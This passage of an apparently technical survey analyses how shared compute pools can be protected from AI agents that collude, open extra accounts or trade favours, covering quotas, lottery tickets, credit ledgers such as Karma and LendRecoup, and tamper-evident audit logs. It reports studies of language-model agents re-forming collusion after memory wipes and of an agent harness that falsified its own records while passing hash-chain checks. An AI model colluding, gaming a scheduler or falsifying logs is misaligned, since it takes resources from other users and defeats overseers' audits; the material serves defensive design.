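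Records are harder to keep when agents start other agents. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture in which delegated authority may not exceed the parent's and the line of delegation must stay visible. Ordinary traces, they note, may record every call without showing which actions belonged to which delegation, so their design attaches identifiers for the delegation, the parent and the original purpose to the work as it passes between agents. They do not measure how well such records survive in practice.

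For compute, limiting each subagent to its parent's authority is not enough. If a parent with ten processor-hours starts nine subagents with ten hours each, its owner gains 90 hours. The hours the parent keeps and those it hands down must total no more than ten. Permissions are different because nine subagents can all read the same file without using it up.

Even with an accurate record of parents and children, the scheduler can charge work to the wrong owner. An agent may send a job to a shared testing service that queues it under the service's account, or ask another owner's agent to run it as a favour. In both cases, the scheduler correctly identifies who owns the program that submitted the job, but charges that owner instead of the one whose agent wanted the work done. Some agents may also have no traceable owner. Putting them all under one quota keeps them from gaining a larger share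 by adding more agents, and gives honest owners a reason to identify theirs.

### Separate owners acting together

Counting by owner doesn't stop a coalition of real, separate owners from holding most of the pool. Nine owners out of ten are together entitled to 90 per cent of it without using false accounts, though the tenth still has 10 per cent.

With token buckets, that share may arrive very late. Suppose the pool has ten processors, and each of the ten owners has a bucket that gains one processor-hour per hour and holds up to 8. The nine coalition members start with empty buckets and stay idle for eight hours, accumulating 72 processor-hours between them. They then fill all ten processors and queue more work before the tenth owner submits anything. They use ten processor-hours per hour and regain nine, so their buckets take 72 hours to empty. Under first-come-first-served, the tenth owner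 can wait three days with a full bucket. Over the 80 hours, the coalition has used 720 of 800 processor-hours, which is the 90 per cent its members were entitled to.

A max-min fair scheduler would prevent the long wait by giving the tenth owner a processor when it asked or, if the scheduler could not preempt, when the next job ended. The coalition could still keep its spare capacity to itself. If four of its members are idle, a scheduler that shares out their quotas equally gives each of the six active owners 16.7 per cent of the pool. If the idle members can instead pass their quotas directly to their allies, the tenth owner stays at 10 per cent.

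### Limits on passing priority

Operators can limit favours directly, most crudely by capping how many each owner may do in a period. Suppose each owner may promote one job a day, no job runs longer than two hours, and there is one processor. Five owners acting together can then delay an outsider by up to ten hours a day. The maximum delay grows with the size of the coalition, so it may be better to cap how many times other jobs can pass a waiting job. If a job can be passed only twice in total, it is delayed by at most four hours, however many owners conspire.

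**Banning repeated pairs**, so that no agent may help the same partner twice in a period, would stop two agents from promoting each other day after day. But a group of five agents could still use 20 combinations of giver and receiver in each period. Three agents can get round a ban on returned favours by helping each other in a ring, with the first promoting the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

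Such a ban may also give an operator only a short respite if agents quickly form the same habit with new partners. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests this with language-model agents in a joint-task game rather than a compute queue. Once both agents in a pair have twice accepted a rewarded collusive move, the experimenters wipe one agent's memory without telling either agent, so that it acts as a new partner under the same name. They then measure how often collusion forms again within five episodes.

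**Fees** make a favour cost something, as in the GPU queue of Huang and colleagues, where agents can pay for a guarantee that changes the order. A flat fee stops only favours worth less than the fee. If finishing two hours earlier is worth 10 credits to an agent, a fee of 6 will not deter it, and the agent it overtakes still waits longer. Fees deter even less if they are returned to all users equally, because a coalition of nine owners out of ten gets 90 per cent of its money back.

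An operator could instead set the fee equal to the cost of the delay and pay it to the delayed agents. An agent would then pass others only when its gain exceeded their loss, and the fee would cover that loss. But the operator has to know what an hour's delay costs each waiting agent, and an agent that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

**A rule against delaying outsiders** needs no prices. It permits any favour that leaves everyone outside the pair finishing no later than before. Suppose E, F, G and H are waiting in that order for one processor, with jobs of 2, 3, 4 and 1 hours:

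| Favour | E finishes at hour | F | G | H | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | – |
| E and H swap places | 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| E and G swap places | 9 | 7 | 4 | 10 | No, F is delayed |
| E keeps its place and moves H ahead of F | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | No, F and G are delayed |
| E and G trade two hours of processor time | 9 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Yes |

Two agents may swap places if the job that moves forward is no longer than the one that moves back, or if no other agent is between them in the queue. In the last row, E and G trade hours instead of places. G runs during E's two hours, pauses while F runs, and finishes at hour 7. E then takes the remaining two hours of G's slot. Such a trade never affects other agents, because their hours don't move. It requires a job that can pause, and the scheduler has to stop a job that overruns the hours it received. Swaps need the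 same safeguard, because otherwise an agent could understate the length of the job it moves forward.

The rule has a loophole. E might have no job and have reserved two hours only to give them away. If E had stayed out of the queue, F would have finished at hour 3. If E gives its place to H, F finishes at hour 4, earlier than under the original queue but an hour later than it should have. A used the same trick to pass surplus processors to D in the pool of 24. The operator can close the loophole by letting a place lapse unless its holder has a real job to run, though this may be difficult to check.

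With that addition, two agents can exchange favours as often as they like without harming anyone else. The rule would forbid the promotions in Huang and colleagues' queue, because an agent that has just had its turn has no place in the queue to give up and can only move its ally past those who are waiting. The main drawback is that the rule also forbids some sensible favours. Moving a six-minute job ahead of a ten-hour job delays the longer job's completion by only 1 per cent, and most operators would want to allow that.

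### Tickets and currencies

*Lottery Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1994) describes an early operating-system scheduler that allows transfers of priority but limits their effects. The scheduler gives programs tickets and repeatedly draws one at random. The program with the winning ticket runs for a short time and keeps its tickets for later draws. A program with 30 of 100 tickets receives about 30 per cent of the processor's time in the long run. Waldspurger and Weihl built a prototype for Mach 3.0, the core of an operating system, and found that it added about as much overhead as Mach's standard scheduler.

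A program can transfer its tickets to another, such as a database server whose answer it is waiting for. The server then runs on the waiting program's share, an arrangement the shared testing service lacked. A transfer creates no new tickets, so all other programs keep the same fraction of the total.

Creating tickets is more dangerous, because a program that could issue its own would soon take over the processor. Waldspurger and Weihl therefore introduced currencies. The operator backs each owner's currency with a fixed number of base tickets, and the owner can issue any number of tickets in that currency. Suppose X and Y each have 500 base tickets, and Y gives each of its nine agents 100 tickets in its own currency. Each of these is worth 500/900 of a base ticket, so each agent gets 5.6 per cent of the processor. If Y adds nine more agents with 100 tickets each, each of Y's tickets loses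 half its value and Y still has 50 per cent of the processor. Because only the tickets of busy agents count, Y also keeps its 50 per cent when just three of its agents have work.

*Tickets and Currencies Revisited* (Sullivan, Haas and Seltzer, 1999) considers a program that starts child programs only to collect their tickets. With currencies, the loss falls on other programs funded from the same currency, so agents within a group can favour each other freely without taking resources from anyone outside it.

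Sullivan and colleagues also wanted owners to be able to trade with each other. In their example, programs A, B and C each have 200 tickets for the processor and 200 for memory. If A gives B 50 processor tickets in return for 50 memory tickets, C keeps its third of both resources. If A could instead convert 50 of its own processor tickets into memory tickets, the number of memory tickets would rise from 600 to 650, and C's share of memory would fall from 33.3 to 30.8 per cent. Exchanges protect outsiders such as C because each program receives only tickets that its partner gives up.

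It protects C's entitlement, which may be less than C was getting. If A has no work for the processor, B and C each get half of it, because idle tickets do not enter the draw. But if A lends its 200 tickets to B, B gets two-thirds and C drops to one-third. C still has its guaranteed share, but A and B have kept the spare capacity between them, as the idle coalition members do when they pass on their quotas.

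Currencies can also make it harder for users to leave most of the processor to others. Sullivan and colleagues describe a user who wants to run an unimportant job in the background. If it is the only job in her currency, it receives her entire share, however few tickets she gives it. Their solution lets her move a few of the base tickets behind her currency directly to the job. The total number of tickets stays the same, and the job no longer takes her full share.

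### Quotas in a queue of 20 hours

Lottery scheduling divides time into small slices, which can work badly for jobs that are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose one processor is available for 20 hours, and three owners each have a job that needs 10 hours. An equal cap gives each owner 6 hours and 40 minutes, so all 20 hours are used but no job finishes. Drawing a ticket for each short slice would lead to much the same result, as would any scheduler that gives the three owners roughly equal time.

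If the operator instead draws lots to choose two jobs to run in full, both finish. Each owner has a two-thirds chance of winning ten hours, so its expected compute is still 6 hours and 40 minutes, but the loser gets nothing that day. If the same three owners return every day, the operator can rotate who misses out instead of drawing lots each time. Over three days, each owner then misses one day and finishes two jobs.

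The cap is less harmful if jobs can save their state, because each can run its last 3 hours and 20 minutes the next day. Drawing lots still does well in that case, because two jobs finish on the first day and the third finishes ten hours into the second, when the last capped job would also finish. Equal caps make more sense when a partly finished job is useful, as with a search that can stop early and report its best result so far.

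A lottery needs the same protection against multiple identities as a quota does. Suppose three owners enter a draw for two places. If one of them enters under three names, its chance of winning at least one place rises from 67 to 90 per cent, and each honest owner's chance falls from 67 to 40 per cent. Two real owners who collude gain nothing from the draw itself, since the third owner's chance of winning is still 67 per cent.

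Borrowing could produce the same result without a draw. If one owner lent its 6 hours and 40 minutes to the other two in equal parts, each would have exactly ten hours and could finish. The lender would give up compute that was useless to it that day, but would have little reason to lend it unless it could expect some back later.

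## Theory and simulation: recording favours as credits

An owner that gives up compute today needs some assurance of getting it back. If it relies on one agent to return the favour, the two are exchanging favours, and others may wait longer as a result. With a credit ledger, the whole pool owes the compute instead. The scheduler records how much compute each owner gives up, and the owner can later reclaim that amount from anyone who has taken more than their share.

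A ledger also changes which favours are worth doing. In the queue of K, L and M, K moved M ahead of L and could expect M to return the favour later. M finished two hours earlier and L two hours later, so a ledger would charge M and credit L. K would earn nothing because it gave up no compute. If K stepped aside itself, it would earn the same credit whichever agent ran in its place, so it would have less reason to pick an ally.

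### A scheduler that forgets who lent

Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, start from a pool without a ledger. Three users each contribute one unit of compute per round, and the scheduler applies max-min fairness afresh every time. Each cell shows what a user wants and what it gets:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 |
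| User 2 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 4 |
| User 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 |

User 3 lends its unit twice and gets nothing back when it needs compute itself. It does no worse than it would alone, so the pool still offers the sharing incentive, but the other two users receive four times as much as User 3 for the same total demand.

The gap can grow with the number of users. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which, with ten users, nine want one unit in each of eleven rounds and the tenth wants ten units in the last round only. The nine receive 11 units each and the tenth receives 1.

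### How Karma keeps accounts

Karma is a scheduler for a single resource, which it divides into equal slices. Each of $n$ users has a fair share of $f$ slices per round. The operator chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of that share to guarantee in every round, and the rest goes into a common pool. A round has four steps:

1. Every user receives $(1-\alpha)f$ free credits as compensation for the part of its share that went into the common pool.
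2. Every user gets the slices it asks for, up to $\alpha f$. A user that asks for less donates the difference.
3. The scheduler hands out the donated and common slices one at a time. Each goes to whoever has the most credits among the users who still want more, and costs that user one credit.
4. Donated slices go first, beginning with those of the donor who has the fewest credits. The donor earns one credit for each slice that somebody borrows. Nobody earns anything from a common slice.

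In an example from Vuppalapati and colleagues, three users share six slices. Each user has a fair share of two slices, is guaranteed one and starts with six credits.

| Round | Slices to A, B, C | Credits of A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |

In the first three rounds C needs little, so its credit balance rises. In round 4 A, B and C all want more than their guarantee, and C gets all three common slices because it has the most credits. Each ends with eight slices in total. Max-min fairness applied to each round separately would have given A ten and C five.

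Karma uses credits only to rank users, so the size of the starting balance hardly matters as long as nobody runs out. A user without credits could not borrow even an idle slice. For 100 users with a fair share of 100 slices, Vuppalapati and colleagues suggest ten trillion credits each, which would last about 31 years.

### Karma against colluding users

When $\alpha$ is 0, the user with the most credits is always the one that has received the least so far. Karma then becomes the dynamic max-min rule that Fikioris and colleagues analysed. Under that rule, a coalition gains nothing by over-reporting its needs and can at most double its compute by under-reporting them.

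Vuppalapati and colleagues show that under-reporting can also backfire. If a lone user under-reports and wrongly guesses the others' future demands, its compute can be cut by a factor of $(n+2)/2$, where $n$ is the number of users. With four users, it may be cut to a third.

These proofs cover only $\alpha=0$. Vuppalapati and colleagues leave larger values as an open question, though they ran most of their tests at 0.5. They recommend no particular value. The proofs also assume that users want compute for themselves and don't lie merely to hurt others.

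The ledger still helps somewhat if coalition members can hand slices to each other. In the pool of 24 processors, A over-reported and passed its surplus to D without losing anything, and could have done so every round. Under Karma, A would lose a credit for each surplus processor, as if it had used the processor itself, and would fall behind C in later rounds. This hurts A if it has work of its own coming up. But if A never has any work, its credits are worthless to it, and the coalition can spend them all on D.

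### Karma on a real workload

Vuppalapati and colleagues built Karma into Jiffy, a system that shares fast memory between users, and ran it on Amazon's cloud. They used 15 minutes of changing memory demands from 100 randomly chosen customers of Snowflake, a database company, and had the scheduler reallocate memory every second. Data that did not fit in a user's allocation went to storage that was 50 to 100 times slower.

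With fixed equal shares, the fastest user's throughput was 7.8 times the slowest user's. Max-min fairness reduced that ratio to 4.3, and Karma reduced it to 1.8. Karma and max-min fairness both used about 95 per cent of the memory and had about the same total throughput.

The experiment also included hoarders, which always asked for at least their fair share, even when they didn't need it. A hoarder that switched to honest requests satisfied between 1.17 and 1.6 times as much of its demand, because its donations now earned credits. If everybody hoarded, Karma worked no better than fixed shares. The users in this test hoarded independently, so it provides little evidence about coalitions. Memory is also easier to reassign every second than the processors running a training job, because the job may need all of its processors at once or be unable to use any. Vuppalapati and colleagues list such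 all-or-nothing jobs as future work.

### Credit for machines that nobody borrowed

Karma can leave a user worse off than it would have been alone. Suppose P and Q each contribute two units per round. In round 1, P wants two and Q wants none. In round 2, P wants two and Q wants four. P would have received four units over the two rounds on its own machines.

With $\alpha=0.5$, Karma guarantees P only one of its two units in round 1. P borrows the second from Q's donation, and Karma gives Q a credit for it. Q therefore starts round 2 with more credits than P and receives three units, which leaves one for P. P ends with three units instead of four, although it never used more than it contributed. Dynamic max-min fairness gives the same result because it allocates units using only the totals that P and Q have received.

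Zahedi and Freeman therefore propose a stricter way of keeping accounts, which they call credit fairness. Let $e_i$ be the compute that user $i$ contributes per round and $E$ the sum of all contributions. The user requests $d_i$, receives $a_i$ and can use $u_i=\min(a_i,d_i)$. Its credit balance at the start of the round is $c_i$, which begins at zero and may become negative, and $\Delta c_i$ is the change during the round. A scheduler is credit fair if some system of balances meets five conditions in every round:

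- **Credits follow compute.** A user that uses less than it contributes can gain at most the difference and cannot lose credits. A user that uses more can lose at most the difference and cannot gain any: $\min(0,e_i-u_i)\le\Delta c_i\le\max(0,e_i-u_i)$.
- **Real loans earn credit.** If the other users together use more than they contribute, the excess came from user $i$, which must gain at least that much: $\Delta c_i\ge\sum_{j\ne i}u_j-(E-e_i)$.
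- **No inflation.** The balances together cannot grow: $\sum_i\Delta c_i\le 0$.
- **Only debtors can lose their own machines.** Every user gets its full request or its contribution minus any debt, whichever is smaller: $a_i\ge\min(d_i,\,e_i+\min(0,c_i))$.
- **Lenders come first.** If any user $j$ gets more than $\max(0,e_j+c_j)$, every user $i$ must have either its full request or at least $e_i+c_i$.

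Neither P nor Q borrows in round 1, so both balances stay at zero and each user gets its own two units in round 2. In the three-user example, user 3 enters the last round with two credits, and the other two users owe one each. User 3's adjusted share is $1+2=3$ units, and each of the others has a share of $1-1=0$. User 3 therefore receives the whole pool, and each user ends with three units in total.

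### LendRecoup

Zahedi and Freeman turn these conditions into a mechanism called LendRecoup. If there is enough compute for everybody, the scheduler grants every request. In a shortage, it first serves each user up to its adjusted share, $\max(0,e_i+c_i)$. If the requests within those limits exceed the pool, it divides the pool by max-min fairness, still within the limits. If compute is left over, it goes to the users who have received least so far in proportion to their contributions. A user gains one credit for each unit lent and loses one for each unit borrowed.

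Any scheduler that is credit fair and Pareto efficient also offers the sharing incentive. The proof combines two observations:

1. In every round, a user's useful compute plus the change in its balance is at least what its own machines would have given it. The same therefore holds for its total compute plus its balance.
2. A user can fall below that level in a particular round only if it is in debt, and the scheduler never takes back more than it owes. Its balance afterwards is still zero or negative.

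If a user's total dropped below what it would have had alone, then by the second observation its balance at that moment would be zero or negative. Its total plus its balance would then also be below what it would have had alone, which contradicts the first observation.

The result holds whatever the other users report, so a coalition cannot use false requests to push an honest user's total below what that user's own machines would have provided. It can still influence when the user loses compute. If a user borrows a unit today and somebody reclaims it tomorrow, the user's total is unchanged, but it may have needed tomorrow's unit to meet a deadline. A coalition could leave machines idle to encourage borrowing, then reclaim the units when it expects the borrower to be busy. A user can prevent this by never requesting more than it contributes, but it then gives up most of the benefit of the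 pool.

### Why a fair ledger rewards some lies

No scheduler can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategyproof if it is also anonymous, meaning that its decisions don't depend on who the users are. Zahedi and Freeman prove this with three users who contribute one unit each. Each cell lists users 1, 2 and 3 in order:

| Round | True demands | Received if all are honest | Received if user 1 asks for nothing in round 1 |
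|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Total | | 4, 5, 6 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 |

Credit fairness, Pareto efficiency and anonymity together determine the allocation in every round. If user 1 is honest, only user 3 lends in round 1, so user 3 gets the spare unit in round 2. If user 1 pretends to need nothing, it lends as much as user 3, and anonymity requires them to split that unit equally because their records are identical. User 2 also borrows more in round 1 and is still in debt in round 5, when user 1 gets the whole pool. User 1 gives up one unit and later recovers one and a half, leaving user 3 worse off. Because user 1 gains by lying, a scheduler that meets these three requirements cannot be strategyproof.

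A scheduler can satisfy any two of credit fairness, Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness. Fixed shares are not efficient, ordinary max-min fairness is not credit fair, and LendRecoup is not strategyproof, though a user cannot increase its compute in the current round by lying in that round. User 1 gains from the lie in the example only because it knows the demands of the next four rounds. A coalition of agents that share their job plans might know this too. Zahedi and Freeman leave open whether a scheduler that isn't anonymous could meet all the other requirements.

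They also compared the mechanisms in simulations based on Google's records of a cluster of about 12,500 machines from May 2011. Each simulation had 50 users and 500 rounds of 15 minutes, each user contributed its average demand, and they ran it 50 times. Everybody reported honestly. The averages were:

| Mechanism | Users worse off than alone | Worst-off user's compute relative to being alone | Lowest compute relative to highest, adjusted for contribution |
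|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Karma, $\alpha=0.5$ | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Karma violated the sharing incentive for more than a third of users, but even the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent on average. It also divided compute far more evenly than max-min fairness without a memory, which is consistent with what Vuppalapati and colleagues measured. LendRecoup divided compute less evenly than Karma but left nobody worse off. All four mechanisms delivered the same total useful compute. An operator whose users own their machines and could withdraw them has a good reason to prefer LendRecoup. If one company owns the whole pool and its teams cannot leave, evenness may matter more.

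### Remembering partners instead of balances

OurGrid let research laboratories lend each other idle computers without a central ledger. In its Network of Favors, each laboratory kept its own record of the compute it had received from each of the others, minus what it had returned. When several laboratories wanted its idle machines, it served the one with the highest balance first. Free riders, which borrowed without lending, came last whenever machines were scarce.

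Pairwise records are hard to forge, because each laboratory counts only what it has received. The balances could not fall below zero, so a laboratory in debt had nothing to gain by returning under a new name. But the records do not capture favours that could be repaid through a third laboratory. If laboratory 1 lends to 2, 2 lends to 3, and 3 has idle machines when 1 needs them, laboratory 3 has no record of owing 1 anything. In a pooled ledger, laboratory 1 would have a credit that every laboratory recognised.

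Pairwise memory is also of little use in a large pool, because the same two users rarely meet. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) instead give each user a single counter that sums up its past giving and taking, so users don't need to remember their partners.

For preventing monopolisation, the more important difference is who benefits. Agents that rank each other by favours received will serve old partners before newcomers. This did little harm in OurGrid, where each laboratory lent out its own machines. In a shared queue, agents would give each other priority on compute that belongs to everybody, as K and M did when they promoted each other past L.

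### Bidding with credits

Karma and LendRecoup treat every unit of compute as equally valuable to the user who requested it, but a user might gladly give up compute on ten quiet nights for one hour of it before a deadline. In a karma auction, users bid credits for priority, so they can save their credits for the occasions that matter most. The scheduler collects credits from the winners and distributes them among the users.

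The bids show how urgent users' jobs are because the allocation repeats. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem by Hylland about single allocations without money. Under this theorem, a strategyproof and always efficient rule can do no better than pick users at random and give each their favourite remaining option. If users were asked only once how urgent their jobs are, they would all claim the maximum, but with a budget of credits, claiming the maximum today leaves them fewer credits for tomorrow.

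Food banks in the United States already use such a system to bid for donated food. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* that it increased participation and the flow of donations. They also ran an online experiment with 400 people, who played in 20 groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Everyone started with nine credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired participants at random, showed each one how urgent the resource was to them, and gave them ten seconds to bid against an anonymous opponent. The higher bidder won, scored points equal to their urgency and paid their bid, and the software shared out all payments equally.

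In half of the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was usually 1, but 9 in a quarter of cases. Some groups could bid any whole number of credits they held, and others had to bid either half their credits or nothing. Participants' pay depended on their scores and averaged $9.61.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than they would have under random allocation, by up to 17 per cent. The median gain was about 5 per cent in the groups with frequent moderate urgency and 9 per cent in those with rare high urgency. Always choosing the more urgent of the two participants would have raised scores by 33 and 50 per cent on average, so the bidders achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Their most common mistake was to bid too much when urgency was low. The simpler choice between two bids worked about as well as free bidding.

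The gains were widely spread. When Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by their gains and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation, only the lowest tenth did worse. That tenth was largely people who had stopped playing and whose bids the software set to zero. The experiment suggests that inexperienced people can use credits to some advantage. It provides no evidence on coalitions, because participants could not recognise each other, talk or hold several accounts. It also did not test AI agents, which might bid more patiently or find weaknesses that people missed.

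### Extra accounts and pooled credits

The accounts of participants who stopped playing show one such weakness. These participants never bid, but they kept receiving an equal share of all payments, and their balances rose to the ceiling of 18 credits. An owner could keep idle accounts and submit each urgent job from whichever one had the most credits. The ceiling limits how much each account can save, but the owner can open more accounts.

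Karma has a similar problem with newcomers, who start with the average balance of existing users. That is reasonable for a new team, but it lets a user with a below-average balance gain credits by abandoning its account and returning under another name. In the six-slice example, A has 7 credits after round 4 and the others average 8.5. If A returns with 8.5, it gets two slices in round 5 instead of one, and B or C gets one fewer.

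LendRecoup is less exposed to users opening extra accounts when users contribute their own machines, because an account with no machines has no share. Splitting one owner's machines between two accounts doesn't increase the owner's total contribution. If the operator owns the pool and gives each account an entitlement, each new account gets a claim on compute without contributing any, so the ledger, like a quota, needs a record of who owns each account.

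Kash, Friedman and Halpern studied extra identities and collusion in scrip systems, where participants do jobs for each other in return for tokens. Participants with extra identities are more likely to be picked for a job, which usually makes it harder for others to earn tokens. Collusion tended to make everyone better off. Colluders who pool their tokens run out less often, so they can buy more services, including from outsiders.

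That second result may not carry over to a full compute pool. A provider in a scrip system earns tokens by doing a job that takes it little effort. In a full pool, an outsider earns credits by waiting, which helps it only if it can spend them later. A coalition could also exploit a karma auction. Whenever two members met, both could bid zero and save their credits to outbid outsiders. If ten agents in a group of 20 belonged to the coalition, each would face an ally in 9 of 19 rounds on average. Hiding the opponent's identity, as the experiment did, makes this harder, but agents that can exchange messages could tell each other when they were bidding.

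### The queue of 20 hours over three days

A ledger can also organise the rotation in the queue of 20 hours, where three owners each bring a ten-hour job every day and only two jobs fit. Each owner's daily share is 6 hours and 40 minutes. An owner whose job runs borrows 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the owner that waits lends 6 hours and 40 minutes. Each day, the scheduler runs the jobs of the two owners with the highest balances and draws lots if there is a tie. If U loses the first draw and V the second, the balances develop like this:

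| Day | Jobs that run | U's balance | V's balance | W's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V, W | +6 h 40 min | −3 h 20 min | −3 h 20 min |
| 2 | U, W | +3 h 20 min | +3 h 20 min | −6 h 40 min |
| 3 | U, V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with a fixed rotation, each owner finishes two jobs in three days, but who waits now depends on the credit balances. By Huang and colleagues' definition, V and W monopolise the processor on day 1, because they take all 20 hours and U cannot finish. Over the three days, however, they take two-thirds of the hours and U finishes its two jobs. An operator measuring monopolisation in a pool with credits should therefore use a period long enough for favours to be repaid.

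The arrangement works only if demand repeats. The credit is worthless to U if U has a job only on day 1, or if that job loses its value overnight. If everyone knows that day 3 is the last, W has no reason to wait unless the scheduler forces it to.

**Identities must also last.** Before day 3, W could abandon its account and return as a newcomer. Under Karma's rule, it would start with the average of the other two balances, 3 hours and 20 minutes. That would tie it with U and V and give it a two-thirds chance of running a third time in a row. If newcomers started at zero, W would still have to wait on day 3, but it would begin day 4 with a credit of 6 hours and 40 minutes, where its old account would have had none.

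Finally, **owners must not be able to give credits away**. Suppose the pool has a fourth owner with no work, and each owner's daily share is five hours. If the other three split the idle share equally, each finishes four jobs in six days. If the fourth owner instead gives its five-hour daily credit to V, V finishes a job every day, or six in total, while U and W finish three each. V and its ally keep all the spare capacity, as they do with lent lottery tickets.

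A ban on transfers is easy to get round if the fourth owner can submit V's jobs under its own name. The ledger therefore has to charge the owner whose work runs, and its entries are only as reliable as the log the scheduler takes them from.

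## Theory: what an audit of favours can detect and deter

A credit ledger uses the queue log to settle what owners owe each other. An auditor, either a person or a program, uses the same log to look for agents that keep favouring one another and to work out who waited longer because of it.

A small version of Huang and colleagues' GPU queue shows what evidence an auditor has. Agents A, B and C wait in that order for one processor. A and B each have two one-hour stages, and C has one. An agent that finishes a stage and has another left goes to the back of the queue and may then move one other agent to the front. If no agent uses this option, the stages run A, B, C, A, B. If B uses it after its first stage to move A ahead of C, the order becomes A, B, A, C, B. A then finishes at hour 3 instead of 4, C finishes at hour 4 instead of 3, and B still finishes at hour 5.

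### What a log entry needs

A useful entry for B's favour would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Giver and receiver | B, A | Counting who helps whom |
| Their owners | Y, X | Separating favours between owners from those within one owner's share |
| Queue before and after | C, A, B → A, C, B | Finding out whom A passed |
| Agents delayed, and by how long | C, 1 hour | Measuring the harm |
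| Stated reason | "A's result is due at noon" | Giving the auditor a claim to check |

The scheduler can fill in most of this immediately, but until the jobs finish and their true lengths are known, it can only estimate the delay.

The auditor also needs a precise claim to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires a claim to specify, before anyone looks at the records, the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Favours in this pool are fair" fails that test. "In March, no pair of agents delayed an outsider by more than two hours through promotions" could pass once the operator names the log and the decision rule.

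One well-documented delay of three hours would contradict the second claim. Supporting it is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the log holds every promotion. If the queue order is missing for one promotion and no other entry shows a breach, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should report which record is missing, not treat the gap as a breach.

### Altered entries and missing ones

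Anyone who can write to the log could later delete B's favour or change the reason for it. A hash chain exposes such changes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes for controlling what agents may do, each entry $e_n$ has a sequence number $n$ and a hash $h_n$ that also depends on the entry before it:

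$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\,n,\,e_n).$$

If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy stored with entry 41. A program that recomputes the chain from the beginning finds the break and can distinguish a gap in the numbering from a changed entry.

Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, so the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place that person cannot reach. A rewritten chain would end in a hash that doesn't match the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps both the log and the copy. This matters in a pool where the operator's own agents compete with everyone else's.

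The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and credits Crosby and Wallach with a tree-shaped log in which the effort of checking one entry grows with the logarithm of the log's length. Checking one entry in a log of a million takes roughly 20 hashes.

None of this helps with favours that were never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that aims to make every change to an entry detectable, but explicitly does not promise that every event reaches it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with AI coding agents, making the program that runs one of them falsify its own record as it wrote it. The program left out a reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and its hash chain passed verification all 28 times.

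They also kept a second record outside the program, at the points where it calls the language model and acts on its surroundings. In one set of runs, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Carefully reading a single record worked much less well. In another set of runs, the best of three language models recognised 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the unaltered ones, while panels of three people recognised 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent.

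In a compute pool, the scheduler is the obvious choice to keep the independent record, because it carries out every promotion. But its log does not show messages in which A and B agree on a favour, and if B runs A's job under B's own name, the log shows only a job from B. Zhao proves that no sound rule can declare a claim supported if a violation could have happened without changing the independent records. A scheduler's log can therefore support a claim about promotions, but not the claim that agents exchanged no favours of any kind.

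Exchanged favours are also harder to detect when the records are scattered. Suppose B promotes A in the processor queue on Monday, and A repays B on Tuesday with space on a separate storage system. Each system's log shows one unreturned favour. To connect the two, an auditor needs both logs to use the same names for agents and owners, and their clocks to agree. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the screens where people approve agents' actions. One agent's screen may show three tools and another's four, while no screen shows the full sequence of eleven that the two agents set off together.

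Delegation makes favours harder to trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a system that could identify the agent that carried out an action, but only part of the chain of agents that had delegated the task to it. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes combining several parties' records into one graph of commands that shows who instructed whom. An auditor could use such a graph to trace a favour from the agent that used the processor back to the owner who benefited.

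### Favours as a graph

The log of promotions is itself a directed graph, with an arrow from each giver to each receiver. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of favours that agent $i$ did for agent $j$. A simple measure of reciprocity is the share of favours that have a counterpart in the opposite direction:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\min(w_{ij},w_{ji})}{\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}} .$$

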